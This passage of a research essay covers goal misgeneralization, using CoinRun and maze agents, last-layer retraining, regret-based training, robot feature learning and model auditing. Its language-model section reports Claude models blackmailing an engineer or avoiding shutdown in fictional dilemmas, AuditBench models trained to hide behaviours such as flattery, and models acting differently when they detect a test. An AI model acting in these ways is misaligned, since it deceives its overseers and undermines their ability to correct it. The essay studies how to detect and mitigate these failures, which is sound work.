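People had discussed the problem online since at least 2016, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues were the first to demonstrate it experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and nothing else earns any. They trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

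The researchers also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Randomizing just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. The coin was always somewhere in the last fifth of the level during training, but their agents learned to collect coins anywhere in a level.

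A proxy was harder to remove in a maze game, where the agent is a mouse looking for cheese. When the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, the mouse later went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then let the cheese appear anywhere in a square region around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

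In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. In a third game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

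An agent that gets stuck also earns little reward, so Langosco and colleagues needed a way to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. They compared how likely an agent's path τ would be under two mixtures of possible explanations. One mixture consists of agents that each pursue some goal, and the other consists of "devices" that follow fixed rules without a goal. They count low-reward behaviour as goal misgeneralization if, on average,

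p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

In a simple grid, this test assigned a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to paths that led to the goal's old position, and 7% to paths that wandered at random because the starting position had changed.

### A misleading partner

The best-known example from Shah and colleagues is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know at the start. It gained points for visiting the correct next sphere and lost points for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order sometimes accompanied it and could disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order afterwards. The researchers then paired it with a partner that always went to the wrong spheres. The agent kept following and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

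Unlike the blind ventilation controller, the agent received evidence of every mistake, because its inputs included its past rewards. But the network may have discarded this information, because it was of little use while the partner was always right. The agent was also trained to predict where the partner was. This pushed the network to represent the partner, and may have made following it an easier goal to learn.

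In two other experiments, the agent almost certainly represented what it needed. One was a grid game in which the agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step games nearly always had monsters around them. In longer games, they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples even after destroying all the monsters. They could dodge monsters, so their networks must have represented them in some form. Agents trained on 100-step games, which included periods without monsters, did not have this problem.

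The other experiment used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its instructions included ten examples of asking the user for the values of two unknowns and then working out their sum. When the sum was 6 + 2, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. It handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly and could do the arithmetic, so it probably had a way to tell a number from an unknown.

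Whether a missing variable can cause goal misgeneralization depends on the definition. Shah and colleagues require the agent to be capable of the intended task, meaning someone could quickly tune it to do the task well. Their example is an assistant that scores flights by cost, number of stops and whether they are at night. Changing its weights could make it choose the most expensive flight, but not the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for that.

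The blind ventilation controller has a capability failure under this definition, because no tuning could make it respond to carbon monoxide. Its failure could count as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because it competently pursues a goal and gets a bad result. The narrower definition helps identify agents that a little training could fix, while the wider one is more useful for predicting harm, since the fans stay off whether or not training could fix the controller.

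### Inside the game-playing networks

Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun network itself, which consists of an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, but the coin made no discernible difference. Maps of the pixels that influenced the critic showed that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, although the coin may have had some effect.

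They then changed the end wall so the agent could walk through it. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed the critic would have stayed there. But all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. The actor's proxy was to move right, while the critic's was to be next to the wall. A designer who examined only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

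These tests show that the coin had little influence, but the network may still have had a variable for it. Behavioural evidence doesn't settle this either. Shah and colleagues found that their agents earned almost the same rewards when the coin was invisible. Langosco and colleagues' agents missed the coin slightly less often than if they had ignored it completely, so some may have detected it.

The success of the 2% mixture is also hard to interpret, because those agents trained on the mixture from the start, and 2% of 100,000 levels is still about 2,000 levels. The experiment shows that this kind of network can learn to pursue the coin when training gives it an incentive to, but not that the original network already represented the coin and only needed to connect it to its goal.

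The evidence is much clearer for one of the maze networks. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent trained in mazes where the cheese was somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. In about 5,000 test mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. It did so more often when the cheese was close to the fork, so it seemed to have two goals and to switch between them depending on the maze.

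The activations about halfway through the network form 128 grids of numbers. In 11 of these grids, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these 11 grids with those from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

They could also redirect the agent by raising just one of 32,768 numbers, at a position they chose. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This didn't work for every position, and moving the real cheese had a stronger effect, which suggests that the network also tracked the cheese in other ways.

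This agent therefore represented the intended variable and often used it. When it went to the corner instead, the cause was a competing goal. But the cheese could be in any of up to 25 squares during training, so representing its location was useful. This would have been less useful for an agent trained with the cheese always in the same place, so we can't assume that the other maze agents also represented and used the cheese's location.

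In the maze with the yellow line, the agent's world model may lack the intended variable, shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents found the object through a single colour channel, which doesn't require representing its shape, although the researchers didn't show that shape was absent.

### Retraining the last layer

Image classifiers allow a more direct test because their last layer usually computes weighted sums of the features that the earlier layers produce. Researchers can freeze the earlier layers and train a new last layer, which is like replacing the ventilation controller's objective while keeping its world model. If the new last layer succeeds, the network already had the feature it needed in a usable form.

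In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) applied this test to networks that relied on misleading features. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where 95% of the birds appeared against a matching background of water or land. The networks did well on average but poorly on birds with the wrong background. The researchers then trained a new last layer on a small set of pictures in which every combination of bird and background was equally common.

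The table shows accuracy on whichever group of examples the network found hardest, such as waterbirds on land, for this task and three others.

| Task | Misleading feature | Original network | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| How two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

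Much of the failure therefore came from the weights in the last layer, not from missing features. Even when the background matched the bird in every training picture, the network classified birds on a plain grey background with about 94% accuracy in the harder group, compared with 95.5% for a network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds.

The bird networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, so they could have learned features for birds before they saw the misleading backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures with a simple digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the class, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0% on pictures where the halves came from different classes. Training a new last layer still recovered the harder feature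 when the bottom image was another digit or an item of clothing.

When the harder image was a photograph of a car or truck, it did so reliably only if the digit was wrong in at least 1% of the training pictures. Shah and colleagues used the same kind of pictures in their 2020 study of digits and photographs. These pictures are the best candidate here for a case where training failed to make a variable available, although a more flexible decoder might find it.

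Misleading features can dominate early in training even if the network eventually learns the right ones. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a simple model in which the misleading feature has strength β_s and the correct one has strength β_c. If α is the share of training examples in which the misleading feature matches the class, the network initially learns the misleading feature faster when

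β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

With a 95% match, the misleading feature has to be only about 11% stronger than the correct one. A network whose training stops early may therefore lack a feature it would have learned with longer training.

The new last layer also needs the right data. Some earlier studies had reported improvements even with data that had the same kind of imbalance as the original training data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) found that these gains came mainly from a better balance between groups. When the balance was the same as in the original training, retraining the last layer brought no improvement. Similarly, more ratings from ordinary nights would do little to correct a ventilation controller's goal.

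In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found another limit to retraining the last layer. They trained networks to recognize skin cancer in photographs. Nearly half of the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the cancers did. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on cancers without a patch from 64% to 86%, but lowered accuracy on benign cases without a patch from 94% to 78%.

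Some units in these networks responded only to the lesion, and others only to patches. A third group responded to the lesion when there was no patch, and to the patch when there was one. A new last layer can give such a unit more or less weight, but it can't separate the two signals. Le and colleagues caution that their maps of what each unit responds to may be inaccurate. If the maps are right, a variable can be available in ordinary situations but missing in the ones that distinguish the goal from the proxy.

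### Five corrective examples

The difference between a missing variable and an unused one determines what a small amount of corrective training can do. Suppose that the ventilation controller's estimate of carbon monoxide is 0.8S + 0.2T, and the designer trains it on five nights with a boiler fault. On each night, smoke is average (S = 0), the rooms are slightly warm (T = 0.5) and the gas level is high (C = 2). After each night, training changes the weight on every variable by

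0.1 × (value of the variable) × (actual gas − predicted gas)

The table compares a controller that represents C but has ignored it so far with one that represents only S and T.

| | Before training | After, with C represented | After, with C missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on carbon monoxide | 0 or none | 0.84 | None |
| Weight on temperature | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Predicted gas on these nights (actual: 2) | 0.10 | 1.88 | 0.33 |

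The controller that represents the gas nearly corrects its prediction in five nights. Its weight on temperature also rises, but more training on a mixture of nights would lower it. The controller that doesn't represent the gas can only increase its weight on temperature. It becomes more likely to run the fans in a heatwave and still predicts clean air when a fault occurs on a cool night.

The designer could easily misread this as progress, because both controllers' predictions improve. If the second controller has a camera, much longer training could teach its world model to use the colour of the boiler's flame, but if it has only the smoke sensor and thermometer, no number of examples will be enough.

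### An experiment to separate the two explanations

CoinRun would be a good place to measure this difference. A researcher could start with four networks of the same design:

| Network | Training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Coin always at the end | The network under test |
| Coin-seeking | Coin in random places | Shows what to expect when the network uses the coin |
| Coinless | Invisible coin at the end | Shows what to expect when training gives no chance to represent the coin |
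| Untrained | None | Shows how much a new last layer can do with random features |

The researcher would replace the last layers of each network's actor and critic, then train only those layers on 10, 100 or 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. This would show how many levels each network needs before it reliably collects the coin. The researcher would then repeat the experiment with copies of the networks, training every layer.

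If the original network needs about as few examples as the coin-seeking one, it probably represented the coin all along. If the original network, when frozen, does no better than the coinless one, the coin may be missing or stored in a form that a last layer can't use. Replacing the last layer with a more flexible one would help distinguish the two. If that also fails, and retraining the whole network takes as long as retraining the coinless one, a missing variable is the best explanation.

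The new levels would have to break the link between the coin and the end of the level, for the reason Hill and colleagues identified. They should also include coins beside walls and coins in the open, because the original network might detect a coin only when it is next to a wall. As a final check, the researcher could copy activations between levels that differ only in the coin's position, as Mini and colleagues did with cheese. If the retrained agent moves towards the copied position, it is using a variable for the coin, not just a better set of proxies.

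### Trained goals in current language models

Broadly trained language models probably represent most of the concepts their designers want them to act on. When such a model pursues a wrong goal, it is therefore more likely than a CoinRun agent to represent the intended goal's variable without using it. Recent work on alignment training fits this view but doesn't test it directly.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an AI can achieve its goal or avoid a shutdown by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, which reduced its misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more of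 this data.

Training on data in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice produced the same improvement. It took 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 85 million for the dilemmas that resembled the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour, while training on the dilemmas that resembled the test didn't reduce misconduct in audits that differed from it.

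Claude seems to have already had the concepts needed to recognize blackmail as wrong, and training on a small set of conversations about other people's problems seems to have made those concepts affect its actions in more situations. If it had lacked them, so few conversations would probably not have changed its own behaviour so much. Training on dilemmas similar to the test may have taught a narrower goal, such as behaving well only in such scenes. That goal and the broader goal of behaving well in general both fit the dilemma data, just as reaching the coin and reaching the wall both fitted the CoinRun data.

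Two other findings from Kutasov and colleagues support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in a test of research sabotage when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Since the same network could behave better, it already had at least some of what the better behaviour required. The second finding concerns the earlier harmlessness training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, so the absence of tools was a constant feature of training, like the position of the coin. Adding tools to those conversations substantially reduced misconduct, even though the tools didn't help with the user's request.

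Earlier training can also affect how a model generalizes from alignment training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values they were meant to have, then gave them the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could still generalize to different values, depending on the documents. The documents may have determined which existing concept the later training reinforced, but they could also have taught the models something new.

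Researchers at Anthropic report different results on how well such training generalizes. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods took about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the improvements carried over to new benchmarks, to audits with longer conversations and to larger models.

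These results are compatible, because Chen and colleagues chose problems that benchmarks already measure well, while a model's character covers a much wider range of situations. The short training time also suggests that the models already had most of the relevant concepts. However, poor generalization isn't evidence that a concept is missing. The CoinRun and maze agents both generalized poorly, but at least one maze agent represented the cheese.

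Researchers would have to look at a language model's internal states to find out which explanation is right for it. Lindsey describes a shift at Anthropic towards this kind of work, including investigations of what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down the steps, so their written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence, and a model may represent a consideration that it never mentions.

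All the dilemmas in these studies also state the important facts in the text the model reads, so they don't test what happens when the model can't observe the fact its goal depends on, as with the customer-service agent that can't tell whether a problem is solved. Ethical training may make such an agent care more about solving problems, but it doesn't supply the missing information.

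## Whether the substitution can be detected before deployment

Most methods for detecting proxy substitution rely on people who can see something that the agent can't. The company with the customer-service agent, for example, could phone some customers a week after their chats and ask whether the problem had stayed solved. The agent has no variable for that, but the answers would show the company how often the agent leaves customers satisfied when their problem hasn't been solved for good.

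### What a behavioural test needs

The designer of the ventilation controller could test it by releasing carbon monoxide in an empty, smoke-free building and watching the fans. To think of this test, the designer has to know that carbon monoxide levels can rise without smoke. The designer also has to be able to produce that situation, and needs a gas meter to tell whether the air was safe.

Tests before deployment can miss the substitution. A designer who thinks that only fires produce carbon monoxide would have no reason to test the agent with carbon monoxide from another source. Someone testing an agent that manages a power grid can't black out a continent, so they would have to use a simulation, which contains only the variables its developers thought of. A company testing a customer service agent can invent customers whose problems only seem to be solved, but checking whether each problem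 was solved takes more work than counting thank-you messages.

The designer can tell from the blind controller's list of sensors that it will treat a boiler fault like a quiet night, without releasing any gas to test it. A test becomes necessary when the agent has a sensor that could help, such as a camera pointed at the boiler flame, because the sensor list doesn't show whether the world model keeps the flame's colour.

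Failing a test is more informative than passing one. If the fans stay off while the gas rises, the controller doesn't keep the gas level low, but if they come on, it may still be following another proxy. The controller that responds to the boiler's rumbling would pass this test and still fail when a blocked chimney filled the building with gas. Each test rules out only the proxies that don't track the intended variable during that test.

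The agent also has to behave in the test as it would in use. A language model may recognize a test from its artificial details and behave differently. The blind controller can't do this in the boiler test, because it can't distinguish the test from a quiet night. But if the customer-service agent could recognize invented customers and had learned that testers check whether problems are solved, it might take more care with those customers than with real ones. The test would then measure only how the agent behaves when someone is checking.

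### How many random tests it takes

A designer who doesn't know which situations are distinguishing can test the agent in random ones. If a share p of situations is distinguishing, the chance of meeting at least one in n tests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one situation in 1,000 distinguishes the proxy from the goal, the designer needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of encountering such a situation. At one test per night, that takes more than eight years.

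| Share of situations that are distinguishing | Random tests for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1.8% (nights with gas but no smoke in the earlier example) | 165 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | About 300,000 |

The designer also has to notice the failure. If an inspector brings the gas meter on only one night in ten, noticing it takes about ten times as many nights as it would if the inspector brought the meter every night.

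A controller that passes every test can still fail often once it is widely deployed. After 3,000 random tests without a failure, the designer can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. But if the company installs the controller in 10,000 buildings, a rate just below that would still mean almost ten failures every night.

### Training against the worst situation

A designer can have a program search for distinguishing situations during training instead of waiting for one to turn up. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied this approach in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call each possible situation a level and score policies from 0 to 1. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls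 more than C short of the best possible score on the true goal. The share of levels that are C-distinguishing is α in training and rises to β in deployment.

Ordinary training tries to maximize the average score over a fixed mix of levels, but in practice it stops at some policy whose average is within a small ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if α is no larger than ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy everywhere and, once deployed, falls more than βC short of the best possible score. In training, this policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α.

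Suppose the boiler is faulty on one training night in 1,000, and a controller that follows smoke loses one point on each of those nights. Its average loss is 0.001. If training can stop once the average loss is within 0.002 of the best, it can stop at this controller. In a building where the boiler is faulty half the time, the controller's average loss would be 0.5. The theorem shows only that training could end with such a policy. Whether it does depends on other things, such as which features are easiest to learn.

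The alternative is to train on regret, which is how far a policy π falls short of the best possible score on a level θ:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

A second program, the adversary, picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, meaning those where its expected score falls furthest below the best possible. The agent trains to make this worst-case regret as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that any policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret also has an expected score within ε of the best possible in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. This is because an agent that observes everything can in principle have zero regret on every level, so such a policy has a regret of at most ε on each level and therefore on average over any mix.

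An adversary that searches for situations where the controller has high regret can expose the substitution without anyone knowing what the proxy is. For example, a controller that follows smoke has high regret during boiler faults, so the adversary will pick boiler faults. The adversary looks for high regret rather than low scores because searching for low scores might lead it to a building with blocked vents, where no controller can do well and there is nothing to learn.

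The guarantee requires that the agent can train in distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct in those levels. For the ventilation controller, someone would have to simulate or stage boiler faults, and the inspector would have to measure the gas during them. These are nearly the same requirements as for a behavioural test, except that the designer doesn't have to know in advance which situations matter.

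Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three maze games similar to those of Langosco and colleagues. In one, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from one in 100,000 to one in 10.

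With ordinary training, agents followed the proxy in the corner and key games until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the goal. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent the failure. Randomizing 2% of levels greatly reduced it in CoinRun. These results suggest that the share of distinguishing levels a designer needs varies a lot between tasks.

The simpler of two adversaries stored high-regret levels and had the agent replay them. The more advanced one also made small random changes to the stored levels. In the corner game, both prevented the failure when 1% of levels were distinguishing. When the researchers gave the advanced adversary the exact best possible score for each level, it prevented the failure in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tested.

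Outside simple mazes, the best possible score is usually impossible to calculate. The best score the agent has ever achieved on that level can be used instead, but this worked badly in the key game. Agents rarely reached a high score by chance on the distinguishing levels, so the regret estimates were unreliable and the advanced adversary did worse than ordinary training. An adversary also can't replay a situation it has never encountered, so with no distinguishing levels in training, the advanced adversary could prevent the failure only in versions where its random changes could create such a level.

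### When the agent can't observe what matters

If the agent doesn't observe everything relevant, there may be no policy with zero regret on every level. For this case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee that the policy is within ε + g of the best such an agent could do in use, where g is the smallest achievable worst-case regret minus the smallest achievable regret in use.

The blind ventilation controller shows how large g can be. Suppose leaving the fans off during a boiler fault causes a loss of 1, and running them on a quiet night causes a loss of 0.2 in wasted heat. The controller can't tell these nights apart, so it can only choose the share p of smokeless nights on which it runs the fans. Its regret is 1 − p during a fault and 0.2p on a quiet night. The worst-case regret is lowest when these are equal, at p = 5/6, where it is about 0.17.

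Now suppose the boiler is faulty on 1% of smokeless nights. With the same costs, a blind controller would do best on average by leaving the fans off, with a regret of 0.01. So g is about 0.16, and the controller trained on regret does lose that much more than it has to, mostly in wasted heat.

Regret training can't give this controller information about the gas, but it does make the fans run on 83% of smokeless nights, whether or not the boiler is faulty. People are safer as a result, and the heating bills are higher. Regret training would help more with the controller that has a camera but discards the flame's colour. The adversary would keep presenting boiler faults, so that controller would do better in training if it kept the colour, and its regret could then fall towards zero.

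This suggests a way to detect a missing variable, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't test it. If the worst-case regret levels off well above zero however long training continues, the agent may be unable to distinguish the situations the adversary picks. Poor training could have the same effect, so the designer would still have to work out what those situations have in common.

### Errors that form a pattern

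Ordinary training data can also contain signs of a missing variable. The ventilation controller's best-fit proxy leaves 16% of the variance in the inspector's ratings unexplained. This unexplained variance could come from noise in the ratings, an objective too simple to use everything in the world model, or a missing variable.

Two inspectors can check for noise by rating the same nights independently. Random errors in their ratings won't match. But if the gas level causes the prediction errors, both inspectors will find the air worse than predicted on the same nights. If their ratings have a correlation of 0.98, noise accounts for about 2% of the variance, so about 14 of the 16 percentage points are real differences in the air that the controller misses.

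The designer can also look at how the errors are distributed. In the earlier example of 1,000 nights, 80 had smoke and gas, 18 had gas without smoke, and the rest had neither. A controller that predicts gas from smoke alone makes 98% of its total squared error on those 18 nights, whereas noise would normally spread the error over many more nights. If the designer listed the worst nights, they would see that none had smoke, and might then discover that the boiler had been burning badly on each one.

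Examining prediction errors can reveal the substitution only if the proxy and the intended variable have already differed in the data. If the boiler had never been faulty during training, smoke would have predicted the ratings perfectly, leaving no errors to examine. There were likewise no errors to examine in CoinRun when the coin was always next to the wall.

### Robots that can't explain a demonstration

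A robot can look for this kind of misfit itself. The robot arm that learned from people's pushes did so by checking how efficiently a push changed the features it knew about. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the method to full demonstrations. The robot assumes that a person chooses a path x with a probability proportional to

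exp( −β C_θ(x) )

where C_θ(x) is the cost of the path under the weights θ, and β is how closely the person's choices follow that cost. Robots usually treat β as fixed. Here the robot infers β and θ together. If some set of weights explains the demonstration well, β is high for those weights. If none does, the robot ends up with a low β and no clear preference among the weights.

Twelve people moved a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model included three features, among them the distances to the table and the laptop, but not the distance to the person.

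| What people were trying to do | Did the robot know the feature? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right goal, with high confidence for 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their body | No | No clear goal, with low confidence |
| Keep the cup away from their body, from another starting position | No | From some demonstrations, that the laptop mattered, with high confidence |
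| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear goal from one demonstration, but the right goal from all 12 |

When people started from the other position, some of the paths that avoided their body happened to avoid the laptop too. From those paths, the robot adopted the laptop as a proxy, and its confidence level did not reveal the mistake. Other people's paths passed close to the laptop, and when the robot combined all 12 demonstrations, its confidence dropped. More varied data therefore helped, although the robot still slightly favored the laptop.

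The table task produced a false alarm. Under the robot's formula, the best path lowers the cup immediately, but people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked like a poor fit. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people act. They also point out that a more flexible model can explain nearly any demonstration. Misfit is therefore a better warning sign for the two-variable ventilation controller than for a large neural network.

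### Teaching the missing feature

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, added a way to respond to the warning. If the robot's confidence falls below a threshold, it asks the person to teach it a new feature. The person moves the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above the laptop outwards. A network then learns a function φ that should be higher for earlier positions s than for later positions s′. It treats the probability that s ranks above s′ as

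e^φ(s) / ( e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′) )

Every pair of positions on the path provides a comparison, so a path with 31 positions provides 465. An expert needed only four paths to teach the robot the distance to the table or the laptop. Twelve people new to the method taught a simulated arm features that were much closer to the correct ones than those of an untrained network. In tests where the robot was missing one feature, learning it this way led to more accurate rewards than training a network directly on demonstrations of the whole task.

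These robots received the positions of all the objects as inputs, so they could compute the missing feature from information they already had. The blind ventilation controller has no such information, so its designer couldn't teach it about carbon monoxide this way.

People can also neglect a feature that the robot does represent. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) look for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. If someone always keeps the cup upright but passes the laptop at varying distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations, so it names the feature and asks for more demonstrations.

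Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. After the robot named the neglected feature, their new demonstrations raised the learned reward's score by an average of 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible scores. Without guidance, new demonstrations lowered the score by 0.018. When people first watched the robot act on what it had learned so far, their demonstrations still lowered it by 0.016. This is discouraging for designers who hope to correct a robot just by watching it. Participants knew what to look for, because the researchers told them all four goals of the task. The researchers also made sure the robot always named the right feature, which it might not do in practice.

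In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu reduced the work for people by having the robot show them two paths and ask which is better. The robot keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, treats the weights of the neglected ones as unknown, and picks the pair of paths it expects to learn the most from. In simulations, this method scored 13% higher than the standard one after five questions and 11% higher after ten. But if the robot misclassified a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded correct information and started from a worse position.

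Both methods start with a list of candidate features, so they can detect a variable that was neglected in the teaching only if it is on the list. In both studies, the researchers used a language model to identify irrelevant features. A designer could also use one to generate additions to the list. For a ventilation system, a model trained on text about boilers would probably include carbon monoxide, and the designer could then add a sensor for it.

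### Looking inside the agent

Auditors can also examine an agent's internal states. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of such methods for language models. The researchers trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator then examined each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour.

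With ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many texts for the target model to continue, outside the usual chat format. In a related technique from Marks and colleagues (2025), the target writes the user's next message instead of its own reply, which may reveal things it has learned to hide. That technique reached 53.2% when another model wrote the prompts.

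Tools that read or changed the models' internal states helped less. For models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker concealment training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference. Stronger concealment training made the audits harder. Sometimes a tool produced useful evidence, but the investigator didn't use it or drew the wrong conclusion.

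These results may not apply to missing variables. Each of the 56 models contained what the investigator was looking for, and the models often admitted their behaviour before they were trained to conceal it. A model that lacks a variable has nothing to admit, so the auditor has to infer that the variable is absent from a failure to find it.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a variable for carbon monoxide. The auditor's method finds such a variable 58% of the time when it exists, and never reports one that doesn't. If the method finds nothing, the chance that the variable exists falls only to 30%. With a method that finds 95% of existing variables, it would fall to 5%.

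The 58% comes from searches for hidden behaviours, so the calculation is only an illustration. Repeating a failed search may add little evidence, because a probe too weak to read the variable will fail again. An auditor can estimate how often a method succeeds by trying it on similar networks known to use the variable, such as the coin-seeking network in the proposed CoinRun experiment.

Looking for the proxy is often easier than looking for the goal's variable, because the proxy is in the world model. An auditor could raise the smoke level in the ventilation controller's world model, leave everything else alone, and see the fans come on. The auditor could then hold smoke and temperature fixed and change the rest of the world model's state. If nothing else affects the fans, the objective depends only on smoke and temperature, and we can predict that the fans will stay off during a boiler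 fault. This is practical for a small controller, but in a large language model an auditor can't check every other variable that might affect the decision.

### Caution when the goal is uncertain

If testing can't rule out proxy substitution, the designer can make the agent act cautiously. One approach is inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017. As Bobu and colleagues describe it, the robot treats the objective its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer really wants. The designer had certain situations in mind, so the objective may be a poor guide in others. The robot therefore gives a probability to each goal that would have led to similar behaviour in those original situations.

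Suppose the ventilation controller can detect the colour of the boiler flame, which was always blue in training. The rules "run the fans when there is smoke" and "run the fans when there is smoke or a yellow flame" would have led to the same behaviour in training. Now the flame turns yellow. The controller assigns a 10% chance that the designer would want the fans on. Wrongly leaving them off would mean a loss of 100, and wrongly running them a loss of 5. The expected loss is 10 with the fans off and 4.5 with them on, so the controller runs the fans, although nobody specified that a yellow flame was dangerous.

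Bobu and colleagues object that methods like this assess which of the robot's possible goals is right, but not whether any of them is. The blind controller, for example, can be uncertain about how much smoke and temperature matter, but none of its possible goals involves the flame or the gas.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that when every situation available before deployment is non-distinguishing, a designer may need a method that lets the agent ask for help. They cite work by Trinh and colleagues (2024) on agents that detect when a situation is unfamiliar and then accept a penalty to ask an expert what to do.

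However, a distinguishing situation may look familiar to the agent. To the blind controller, a boiler fault looks like the most common kind of night. To be sure of catching the 18 faults in 1,000 nights, it would have to call the expert on all 920 smokeless nights, or about 51 times per fault. With a camera and a detector that flagged every fault and 5% of the other smokeless nights, it would make about 63 calls, or 3.5 per fault. The detector should examine the camera images directly, because if it relies on a world model that discards the flame's colour, a yellow flame will look familiar.

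The expert needs the right information too. If the controller reports only that there is no smoke and the temperature is normal, an expert without a gas meter would probably say to leave the fans off.

### When the testers lack the variable too

Suppose nobody involved has heard of carbon monoxide. The inspector can't rate the air by its gas level, the designer can't plan a boiler test, and an auditor doesn't know which variable to look for. But people can notice harm without knowing its cause. If the inspector rates each night by how well the residents feel, the ratings will be low on some smokeless nights. The controller will fail to predict these low ratings, and its errors will follow a pattern that someone can investigate.

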